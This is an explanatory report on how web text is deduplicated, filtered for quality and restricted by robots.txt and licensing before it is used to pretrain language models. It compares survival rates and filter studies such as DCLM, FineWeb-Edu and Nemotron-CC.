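### Exact copies

Two thirds of the documents that passed Ai2's filters were exact copies. To find them, the pipeline calculates a *hash* for each document, a fixed-length number that depends on every character of the text. Identical texts have the same hash, and changing a single comma produces an unrelated one. The program can therefore keep one document per hash without comparing the texts themselves. Ai2's hashes have 128 bits, which allows 3.4 × 10^38 values. The chance that at least one pair of different texts among 38.7 billion shares a hash is about 2 in a billion billion.

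Ai2 first removed 24% of the documents as copies within a snapshot, then another 43% as copies between snapshots. Most of the duplication thus comes from pooling snapshots, and the main reason is surely that Common Crawl deliberately revisits pages. A developer who uses a single snapshot loses far less to duplication but also has much less text to work with.

### Near copies

Exact matching misses two copies of a news story if the pages show different dates. To catch such pairs, a program has to measure how similar two texts are, usually by their *Jaccard similarity*. The program breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words, then divides the number of sequences the texts share by the number that occur in either.

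The sentences "the council approved the new bridge on Monday" and "the council approved the new bridge on Tuesday" contain seven distinct three-word sequences between them. They share five of these, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71.

Calculating this for every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 8 × 10^19 comparisons. *MinHash* avoids that. It uses a hash function to give every sequence a random-looking number, keeps only the smallest number for each text, then repeats this with other hash functions. Here are two rounds with made-up numbers.

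| Sequence | Monday text | Tuesday text | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved | yes | yes | 52 | 40 |
| council approved the | yes | yes | 17 | 73 |
| approved the new | yes | yes | 88 | 12 |
| the new bridge | yes | yes | 34 | 95 |
| new bridge on | yes | yes | 61 | 66 |
| bridge on Monday | yes | no | 29 | 31 |
| bridge on Tuesday | no | yes | 8 | 58 |

In the first round, the smallest numbers are 17 for Monday and 8 for Tuesday, so they differ. In the second round, both are 12, so they match. Each of the seven sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number overall. The minimums match when that sequence is one of the five the texts share, so the probability of a match is 5/7, which equals the texts' similarity. A few hundred minimums per document are therefore enough to estimate the similarity of documents of any length.

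Ai2 uses sequences of five tokens and 286 hash functions, arranged in 26 bands of 11. Two documents become candidates if all 11 minimums match in at least one band. For documents with similarity s:

chance of becoming candidates = 1 − (1 − s^11)^26

This gives two documents with a similarity of 0.8 about a 90% chance of sharing at least one band, compared with 40% at 0.7, 9% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.5. The program looks up only documents with matching bands, so it never examines most pairs.

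Linking candidate duplicates can group documents that have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C while A and C differ. Ai2 therefore checks each group again, calculating the true similarity of every pair in groups of fewer than 500 documents and running a stricter MinHash on larger ones. It then keeps the most recent capture from each confirmed group.

This step removed 23% of the documents, but the 9.7 billion in the pool probably still include many near copies. Ai2 split the collection into 32 parts and compared documents only within each part. If it assigned documents at random, two near copies had only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part. Thousands of near copies of a page would be reduced to about 32, but if there were only two, both would usually remain.

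Other pipelines use a *Bloom filter*, which needs only one pass over the data. The filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. For each phrase, several hash functions pick positions in the row. If the bits at those positions are all 1 already, the phrase has probably occurred before. Otherwise, the phrase is new, and the program sets those bits to 1. The method never misses a repeated phrase, but it can mistake a new phrase for a repeat if other phrases have already set the same bits.

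Deduplication filters can mistake original text for repeated text and delete it. Gowtham and colleagues drop a paragraph if more than 80% of its phrases appear to be repeats. When their filter was too small for the data, they kept 865 gigabytes instead of 944, wrongly deleting about 8% of the text. If the filter is large enough, the choice of deduplication method has little effect on the model's performance. Li and colleagues found that models trained on data deduplicated with a Bloom filter and with a MinHash-based pipeline scored within 0.2 points of each other on their 22 tasks.

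### Repeated passages

Removing whole duplicate documents still leaves the same legal notice at the bottom of thousands of otherwise different pages. Ai2 finds such passages with a *suffix array*, an alphabetical list of the strings that start at each position in the text and run to its end. For "tartar", the list is "ar", "artar", "r", "rtar", "tar", "tartar". Strings that begin alike are next to each other, so any repeated passage is the shared beginning of two neighbours. Here the neighbours "tar" and "tartar" both begin with "tar", so "tar" occurs twice in the word.

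Ai2 deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words. It also deletes unique text between two such passages if repeats make up at least 80% of the combined span.

*Olmo 3* is inconsistent about whether deduplication keeps a copy of each repeated passage. The main text says at least one copy stays in the collection, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence, so a long quotation that appears on two pages could be deleted from both.

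This step removed only about 1% of documents but 14% of the text, so counting documents greatly understates the loss. The remaining 36.5 trillion bytes make up 8.14 trillion tokens, which means the deleted passages came to roughly 1.3 trillion tokens.

### From the pool to the training mix

Ai2 sorts the pool into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, discards the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic, samples from the rest and repeats some of the best documents. The result is 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, about three quarters of the data for the first stage of training. Because this total includes repeats, dividing it by 8.14 trillion does not give the share of text kept.

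The document count has a similar problem. Ettinger and colleagues state that the 3.15 billion documents are unique. But they list 526 million code documents in the mix from a pool of 167 million, which is possible only if they counted repeats. If they counted web pages the same way, the mix contains fewer than 3.15 billion different documents. The 1.2% in the first table is therefore an upper limit.

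### Survival rates of other pipelines

*DCLM*, the pipeline of Li and colleagues, started with all Common Crawl data from before 2023 (200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens) and produced a final dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. Essential AI's dataset has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. In *From Data to Device* (2026), Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues followed one snapshot through the filters for ELMOD, a small German model from the research institute Fraunhofer IIS. The table also includes two well-known web datasets, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. Gowtham and colleagues ran FineWeb's pipeline and DCLM's reproduction of RefinedWeb's on 10,000 files from the March 2025 snapshot.

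| Pipeline | Starting point | What is left | Unit | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pool | 252.6 billion, from 104 snapshots | 9.7 billion | documents | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3, final mix | 252.6 billion, from 104 snapshots | at most 3.15 billion | documents | at most 1.2% |
| DCLM | 240 trillion, all crawls before 2023 | 3.8 trillion | tokens | 1.6% |
| Essential-Web | over 250 billion, the whole archive in 2025 | 23.6 billion | documents | about 9% |
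| FLUX, without its quality classifier | 424.9 billion, part of one snapshot | 27.2 billion | tokens | 6.4% |
| RefinedWeb (reproduction) | 424.9 billion, part of one snapshot | 24.8 billion | tokens | 5.8% |
| FineWeb | 424.9 billion, part of one snapshot | 24.5 billion | tokens | 5.8% |
| ELMOD | 2.30 billion, one snapshot | 1.87 million | documents | 0.08% |
| ELMOD | 4.83 trillion, from 107 snapshots | 0.94 trillion | words | 19% |

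Some of these rates are approximate. The rates for RefinedWeb and FineWeb use the amount of text that FLUX's extractor found as the starting total. FineWeb's pipeline uses the stricter Trafilatura, so it would have started with less text and kept a larger share of it. The reproduction of RefinedWeb uses Resiliparse, which finds about as much text as FLUX's extractor, so its rate needs little correction. The rate for Essential-Web assumes that its builders started from the whole archive.

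DCLM's rate is low mainly because its last step keeps only the top-scoring tenth of the documents that reach it. Rates should be compared at the same stage of processing, so Olmo 3's pool, taken before any quality filtering, is the fairer match for Essential-Web or FLUX. If Olmo 3's source documents averaged 1,200 tokens, as DCLM's do, it started from about 300 trillion tokens and its pool holds about 2.7% of them.

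The percentage of text left after deduplication also depends on how many snapshots are pooled. When Gowtham and colleagues pooled two snapshots from late 2025, removing copies took out about a third of the tokens. Ai2 pooled 104 and removed three quarters of the documents that had passed its filters. Each extra snapshot adds text but lowers the percentage kept, so a low rate can mean that the developer used more of the archive. FineWeb removes copies only within each snapshot, which helps it reach 15 trillion tokens, some of them repeats.

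ELMOD kept 0.08% of its 2.30 billion documents, mostly because it selected only German text. The German filter passed 19.2 million documents (0.83%), and later steps kept 1.87 million of those (9.7%). Most of the later loss came from rules on features such as word length and common words, which kept 23% of the documents they checked.

Even so, 0.08% is probably several times too low. Gold and colleagues also report that one snapshot yields about 10 billion German words after filtering. Spread over 1.87 million documents, that would be 5,400 words each, about eight times the average in Olmo 3's pool, so the document counts may cover only part of a snapshot. The 19% in the last row is high because the starting 4.83 trillion words appear to be German text only.

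Low survival rates are also partly due to Common Crawl itself. For Olmo 3, Ai2 ran a separate crawl aimed at academic sites and collected 238 million different PDFs. It extracted the text, checked the language, removed near copies and documents with private information, and applied a final set of rules, which left 108 million, or 45%. Near copies made up only about 2%.

### What happened to the other 96%

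Olmo 3's 3.8% leaves out about 96% of the web, but not all of that is junk. We can roughly break it down by assuming a share of English. In FLUX's sample, 34% of documents passed the English filter. Zhang and colleagues counted English as the main language of 45% of pages in another snapshot. The table applies both shares to Ai2's 252.6 billion documents.

| What happened to the documents | If 34% are English | If 45% are English |
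|---|---|---|
| In another language | 66% | 55% |
| In English, removed by rules | 18% | 30% |
| Passed the rules, removed as copies | 12% | 12% |
| In the pool | 4% | 4% |

On these assumptions, the rules removed between 18% and 30% of all documents for reasons other than language. Ai2 filtered before it looked for copies, so many of those documents were copies. If copies were as common among rejected English documents as among accepted ones, between a third and a half of all distinct English documents made it into the pool, roughly ten times the headline rate.

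The documents in other languages are also useful, since a developer building a German or Japanese model would start from them. Even text that fails the rules has some value for training. Gold and colleagues trained a model on 20 billion tokens of German text that their document rules had rejected. It did worse than the models they trained on accepted text, but its scores still rose during training.

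## How strict the quality filter should be

Text that passes the fixed rules and isn't a copy can still be of little use for training. Many developers therefore add a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores every page, and drop the pages with low scores. This step can remove nine tenths of the remaining text. Whether it makes sense to remove that much depends mainly on the size of the model being trained and the compute available.

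### Teaching a classifier what is good

For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text: synthetic instructions and answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The other half were random pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. The classifier uses only the words and two-word phrases on a page to score how likely it is to belong with the good examples. Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

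With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average on their 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2. The six other filters they tried did worse. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and keeping the fifth of pages with the best link ranking gave 26.1, lower than with no quality filter. Runs with a 7-billion-parameter model showed that the threshold and the choice of pages used as good examples also mattered.

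| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

The public version of RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on the same test. Using a classifier that selected pages like Wikipedia was therefore probably worse than using no classifier.

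In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a language model's ratings instead of ready-made examples. They had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on primary and middle school so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

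A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. But the filter also raised the share of pages on education and history, and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages.

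Both filters thus select text that helps models pass exams. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a longer test of DCLM's filter, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens scored 63.1% on MMLU with the filter and 54.6% without it. With the filter, the model's average over ten benchmarks rose by only 1.5 points, and four of the ten scores fell slightly.

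Quality filters are also weaker on programming. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, trained models on web text chosen either by DCLM's classifier or by a method that maximises variety. The classifier's text gave better results on language tests (50.2% against 48.9%) but worse predictions of program code (2.67 bits per byte against 2.56, where lower is better). A random sample did worse than the classifier's text on both (47.7% and 2.73), so the filter still improved code prediction, but by less than the variety method did.

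### What the classifiers pick out

It is natural to assume that a classifier finds the web pages most like its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that this is only half right. If a type of page makes up a share g of the good examples and a share c of the crawl, an ideal classifier gives it this score:

score = g / (g + c)

Suppose recipes make up 4% of the good examples and 4% of the crawl, while physics explanations make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl. Recipes score 0.5 and physics explanations 0.91, although recipes are four times as common among the good examples. A page scores high if it is both typical of the good examples and unusual for the crawl.

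Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of text, using several sets of good examples. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose with strictness, but with most of the sets, the models' loss on the good examples themselves fell and then rose. For two sets, the strictest selections left the model worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on unfiltered text. When the team split one set by classifier score, loss kept falling only on the high-scoring examples. Filtering evidently helps mostly by removing pages that are typical of the bulk of the crawl, and the team advises against searching for a tiny "golden" subset.

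They also report that filtered web text can train a better model than the good examples used to build the filter. They treated the top 20% of the crawl as a new set of good examples, trained a second classifier on it and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1% had also been filtered much more strictly.

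### The cost of discarding nine tenths

A strictly filtered dataset contains less distinct text than its token count suggests. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that removing near copies would shrink DCLM from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1.0 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to 0.2 trillion. A developer who trained on 15 trillion tokens of DCLM would go over the same text about 15 times.

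The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. If FineWeb-Edu accepted a score of 2 instead of 3, it would have 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). About 1.1 trillion of them would be distinct.

Su and colleagues at Nvidia instead combined three classifiers. One was DCLM's, and the other two followed FineWeb-Edu's method with ratings from different language models. Each classifier sorted all documents into 20 groups of equal size, and each document kept the best of its three ranks, so it needed a high score from only one classifier. This adds a lot of text because classifiers disagree. In one snapshot, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers chose 11.4 million documents between them, but only 10% of these were on both lists.

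Combining the three raised the share of text labelled high quality from 9–14% for each alone to 25%. Models trained on this larger selection averaged 59.4 on nine benchmarks (not counting MMLU), slightly above the 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on the smaller selections. Some of that gain may have come from repeating text less, since the smaller selections had less text to fill training runs of the same length.

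The team also stopped applying fixed rules to pages with high quality scores, because the rules were deleting 18% of the best text. This raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% and left the average of the other tests about the same.

The full dataset has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens from the web and 1.9 trillion that a model produced by rewriting web pages. To compare datasets, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset under test.

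| Dataset | Distinct web tokens | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 1.1 trillion | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The two FineWeb-Edu rows are the most direct test of strictness, because only the threshold differs. The looser version had about five times as much distinct text and did just as well. Nemotron-CC's high-quality part did best, but nearly half of it is question-and-answer text written by a model, so its lead over DCLM isn't due to filtering alone.

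Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Their averages over ten benchmarks were much closer, at 64.7% and 64.2%. The result shows that the larger dataset can support a long training run, but not how it compares with DCLM at that length, because nobody trained an equivalent model on DCLM and more than half of the text came from other sources.

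### Why larger models need looser filters

The trade-off between quality and quantity first became clear with models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl with training on the best 10%, as chosen by a popular filter. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times, so it still had more to learn from the weaker data. With another filter, the best share to keep also grew with longer training, from the top 10–20% in the shortest runs to the top 40% in the longest.

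Developers of language models face the same choice between repeating good text and adding weaker text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Fang and colleagues repeated good text until it matched a loosely filtered dataset in size. The repeated text could give better models at low compute, but Fang and colleagues could only speculate about high compute.

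Repetition isn't the only reason to loosen a filter. The experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* assumed that there was always enough fresh text, and the best threshold still loosened. The team ranked Nemotron-CC's documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained compute-optimal models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. They summarised the best choice with a formula, in which C is the training compute in FLOP:

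best share to keep, in % = 0.00004 × C^0.25

The formula gives 4% at 1e20 FLOP, 13% at 1e22 and 22% at 1e23. These are shares of the text left after rule-based filtering and deduplication, not of the raw crawl. The formula reaches 100% at about 4e25 FLOP, well below today's largest runs. But it was fitted to runs of at most 6e21 FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation, and the team warns that another curve might fit better near 100%.

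When the team kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best threshold loosened much more slowly. Model size therefore seems to matter more than compute itself. A small model has limited capacity, and text that is only slightly useful takes up some of it.

### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. Their title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more compute eventually beat methods built on human judgement. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they varied the model size and the number of epochs to find the lowest loss any run could reach, regardless of compute. They measured loss on three English collections: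 C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic Cosmopedia.

The experiment used the smallest sample to compare the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The last column applies the same percentages to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Left from 670 million | Left from 240 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 121 trillion |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 109 trillion |
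| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 68 trillion |
| RefinedWeb (all rules) | 13% | 87 million | 31 trillion |
| DCLM (rules, deduplication and classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 5 trillion |

At low compute, the unfiltered text performed worse than all five filtered versions. With the 15-million-parameter model, even after 100 billion training tokens, it looked unlikely ever to beat the text from the four looser filters. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so sooner with larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text achieved the best result overall. More than 70% of that text had failed the English filter, yet training on it lowered the loss on English.

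DCLM's filter was at a clear disadvantage, because 14 million tokens is very little for a large model. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered text still gave better results. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were roughly consistent with the losses, but much noisier.

They then deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters that looked like words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. With the random strings, the 330-million-parameter model almost caught up with the same model trained without junk. With the shuffled pages, it did better than without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the junk was eight times the size of the real text. In that case, its loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page has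 lost its grammar, but a model can still learn from it that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together.

Shuffled pages did make the model worse at one thing, predicting the first word of a normal document, because it needs a few words to tell whether a page is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model handles bad text with parts that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to do this. They prove a version of the claim for a simple linear model, which is suggestive but far from a proof about language models.

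On this account, the harmful text is wrong but looks reliable. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. To see how common such text is, the team searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer were at least 12 times as common as pages that contradicted it. Most of the pages did neither. Results from four academic subjects are also weak evidence about pages on health advice or politics.

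### Testing the 1e30 prediction

When more text is available, it takes more compute for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data. Mohri and colleagues measured this only for RefinedWeb's filtering rules. The figures below are for their 1-billion-parameter model, with compute calculated by the rule 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Epochs needed to beat RefinedWeb | Approximate compute |
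|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 4e18 FLOP |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 4e19 FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 6e20 FLOP |

For a model of fixed size, 15 times as much text required about 150 times the compute. If the sample is too large for the model, there is no crossing point, as happened with the 80-million-parameter model at 10 billion tokens. Model size therefore has to grow with the amount of text.

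Mohri and colleagues fitted two lines to predict what would happen with all 240 trillion tokens. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4, and the other assumes four epochs. In both, the crossing is near 1e30 FLOP, about a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Training compute would reach that level in a little over four years if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

The agreement between the two lines is less reassuring than it seems. At 1e30 FLOP, training on 600 tokens per parameter means a model with 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs over the pool, while training for four epochs means a model with 174 trillion parameters. Both lines also depend on the same measurements. Each model size contributes one point, so each line has at most five, and some of the crossings behind those points are extrapolated from unfinished runs. The full pool is 24,000 times as large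 as the largest sample, and 1e30 FLOP is more than a billion times the compute of the last row in the table. An error of a factor of ten in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

Duplicates are another problem. A sample of 670 million tokens contains about one in every 360,000 tokens in the pool, so it rarely includes two copies of the same page. In the full archive, two thirds of the documents that passed Ai2's filters were exact copies, so four epochs over the raw pool would mean dozens of passes over popular pages. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their conclusion. The repetition might even help the unfiltered text, because pages with many copies tend to be better than average. When Penedo and colleagues removed near copies across all snapshots, the text that remained from one 2013 crawl was worse for training than the text they had deleted, with more adverts and lists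 of keywords. Nobody has tested whether the benefit of repeating better pages outweighs the harm from repetition.

The experiments also used only dense models, whereas many of the largest models today are mixtures of experts, which may be less stable when trained on junk. The text was all from before 2023, so it contains very little of the machine-written material that now makes up between a tenth and a third of English pages. Language models can produce a lot of fluent text with factual mistakes, which is the kind Mohri and colleagues expect to do harm.

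Finally, the prediction is about when the whole crawl would beat text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. A better filter, or adding rewritten versions of the good text, could push that point further away. Giving weak pages a lower weight instead of dropping them could do the same, but the experiments didn't test this. The finding that large models can learn from text that filters reject is well supported at small scale. The figure of 1e30 is a rough guess at when that would justify using the whole crawl.

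### No fixed usable share

The share of the web that is usable for training depends on the filter. The same 240 trillion tokens yield 5 trillion with DCLM's filter, 31 trillion with RefinedWeb's rules alone and 240 trillion with no filter, and each can be the right choice for some developer. The 5 trillion figure is an estimate from a small sample. Li and colleagues got 3.8 trillion from the full pool, probably because it contained more duplicates to remove.

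A strict filter is clearly worth using for a model with a few billion parameters and a modest training run. In the benchmark-matching experiments, training on unranked text took 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same scores as training on the best tenth. A strict filter is probably also worth using for many small models that developers overtrain on purpose, because the best threshold loosens only slowly as training gets longer.

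For the largest models, the best policy today is probably to keep most of the text that survives rule-based filtering and deduplication, and to use quality scores to decide how often the model sees each page. The benchmark-matching formula favors this policy above 4e25 FLOP, while Mohri and colleagues' estimate implies that the raw crawl is still a bad choice at 1e27 FLOP. Both are extrapolations, but the compute-optimal rule supports the same policy. Under that rule, a run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and Nemotron-CC has only 4.4 trillion distinct tokens from the English web, so discarding nine tenths of the text would make a large shortage much worse.

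## Which pages may be used: blocking, licences and copyright

Developers who obey publishers' rules for crawlers lose a modest share of the text that passes every filter, about 8% in one large dataset in early 2025. The share is much larger for the biggest sites and for news publishers.

### How a site refuses crawlers

Site owners usually restrict crawlers with *robots.txt*, a plain text file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should not visit. The example below disallows the whole site for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and one folder for all other crawlers.

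```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

Crawlers may visit any page that a site's robots.txt file doesn't close to them. Owners who want to refuse only AI crawlers therefore have to name each one, and some get the names wrong. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites refused "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic doesn't recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. Companies also run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI collects training text with GPTBot and fetches pages for ChatGPT users with ChatGPT-User. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that text from a site that refuses only GPTBot could still end up in training data if a company trains on its users' chats.

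Robots.txt is only a request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a TollBit report that 30% of all scrapes violate robots.txt. TollBit charges bots for access to websites. The findings can both be true, because many scrapers belong to less well-known operators or hide who they are.

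A site's *terms of service* are also only a request to crawlers, most of which never read them. But they are a legal agreement, so they may help an owner in court. They can also forbid a particular use, such as AI training, whereas a standard robots.txt file can only disallow particular crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, has tried to add this ability to robots.txt with a line that permits search and disallows training. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that this line also only expresses a preference and doesn't block crawlers.

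*Network-level blocking* stops a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Cloudflare can do this for the sites behind its network, which make up over 20% of the web. It has to recognise the crawler first, so one that poses as an ordinary browser may get through.

A *paywall* stops a crawler only if the server withholds the text. Some sites send the whole article and use a script to hide it in the reader's browser. A crawler that doesn't run scripts, such as Common Crawl's CCBot, still receives the full text. This may explain why publishers accuse Common Crawl of archiving paywalled articles, while Common Crawl says it never logs in or goes behind paywalls.

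### Copies already in the archive

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, checks robots.txt when it fetches a page, so the archive still holds pages from sites that blocked it later. Publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their pages. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) says that staff can't edit archive files after publication without breaking the files' integrity. Instead, they leave the addresses out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools. PPC Land, citing an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that none of the archive's content files appears to have changed since 2016.

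Common Crawl (2025) also publishes a registry of every legal opt-out request it has received, to alert people who use the archive. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the registry includes the BBC, The Guardian and Reuters, and that a single entry from a US trade association covers more than 900 news sites. Developers can use the list to delete those sites from a dataset, but nothing in the archive forces them to. In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding the removal of its members' articles from existing datasets.

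A site's refusal also doesn't prevent crawlers from collecting copies of its text on other websites. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed every document from FineWeb-Edu whose site refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. The share of documents containing a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces that also occurs in New York Times articles fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

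### How much text sites have closed off

*Consent in Crisis*, by the Data Provenance Initiative, was the first large audit of the sites behind the web datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Ai2's Dolma. Longpre and colleagues took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each dataset, which came to 3,950 after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 random domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. For each domain, they collected versions of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024 from the Internet Archive. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

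In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets were restricted. By April 2024, 5–7% were, and among the largest domains the share had risen from under 3% to 20–33%. Between those dates, OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners refuse them by name.

Counting a token as restricted when the site's owner blocks at least one AI crawler overstates what any single developer loses. In C4's largest domains, owners blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3% each, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%.

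Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does, between 43% and 53% of tokens depending on the dataset. These figures are much less certain than those for robots.txt. The 95% range is 28% to 58% for C4 and 22% to 83% for RefinedWeb, and much of the classification of terms was done by software.

Later studies use different units and samples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million most visited websites in September 2025. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) gives a share for Cloudflare's customers a year later.

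| Source | Date | What it counts | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three web datasets | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in their largest domains | 20–33% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites, refusing CCBot | 9.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites, refusing GPTBot | 10.6% |
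| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand sites, refusing GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Rijo | September 2026 | Cloudflare sites, blocking AI training | 17% |

Blocking has probably spread since 2024, but we can't tell from the table how fast. Cloudflare's 17% is higher than the shares for the top million sites, perhaps partly because its customers can block training with one click. Since July 2025 the company has also blocked AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise.

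Few site owners block AI search crawlers. Under 1% of sites on Cloudflare refuse search crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of 569 startup websites, found that three blocked an AI search crawler and 82% had no rule naming any AI crawler.

This preference for search caused a problem for Cloudflare, because Google, Apple and Microsoft run crawlers that serve both search and training. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September a site that blocked training would also block these mixed crawlers, and so risk disappearing from search results. Cloudflare replaced that plan with one described in its *Have it both ways* (2026). Mixed crawlers can still visit for search, and the site refuses training through a rule in robots.txt, which is again a request rather than a block. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern,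 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour such requests, and Rijo reports that Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

Blocking also lets owners charge for access. In 2025 Cloudflare opened a marketplace where crawlers pay for each visit. In July 2026 it announced a switch to paying publishers by how often AI services use their work, since a company can crawl an article once and use it many times (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. All three work for Cloudflare, which sells these tools, and their count doesn't show how much text the agreements cover.

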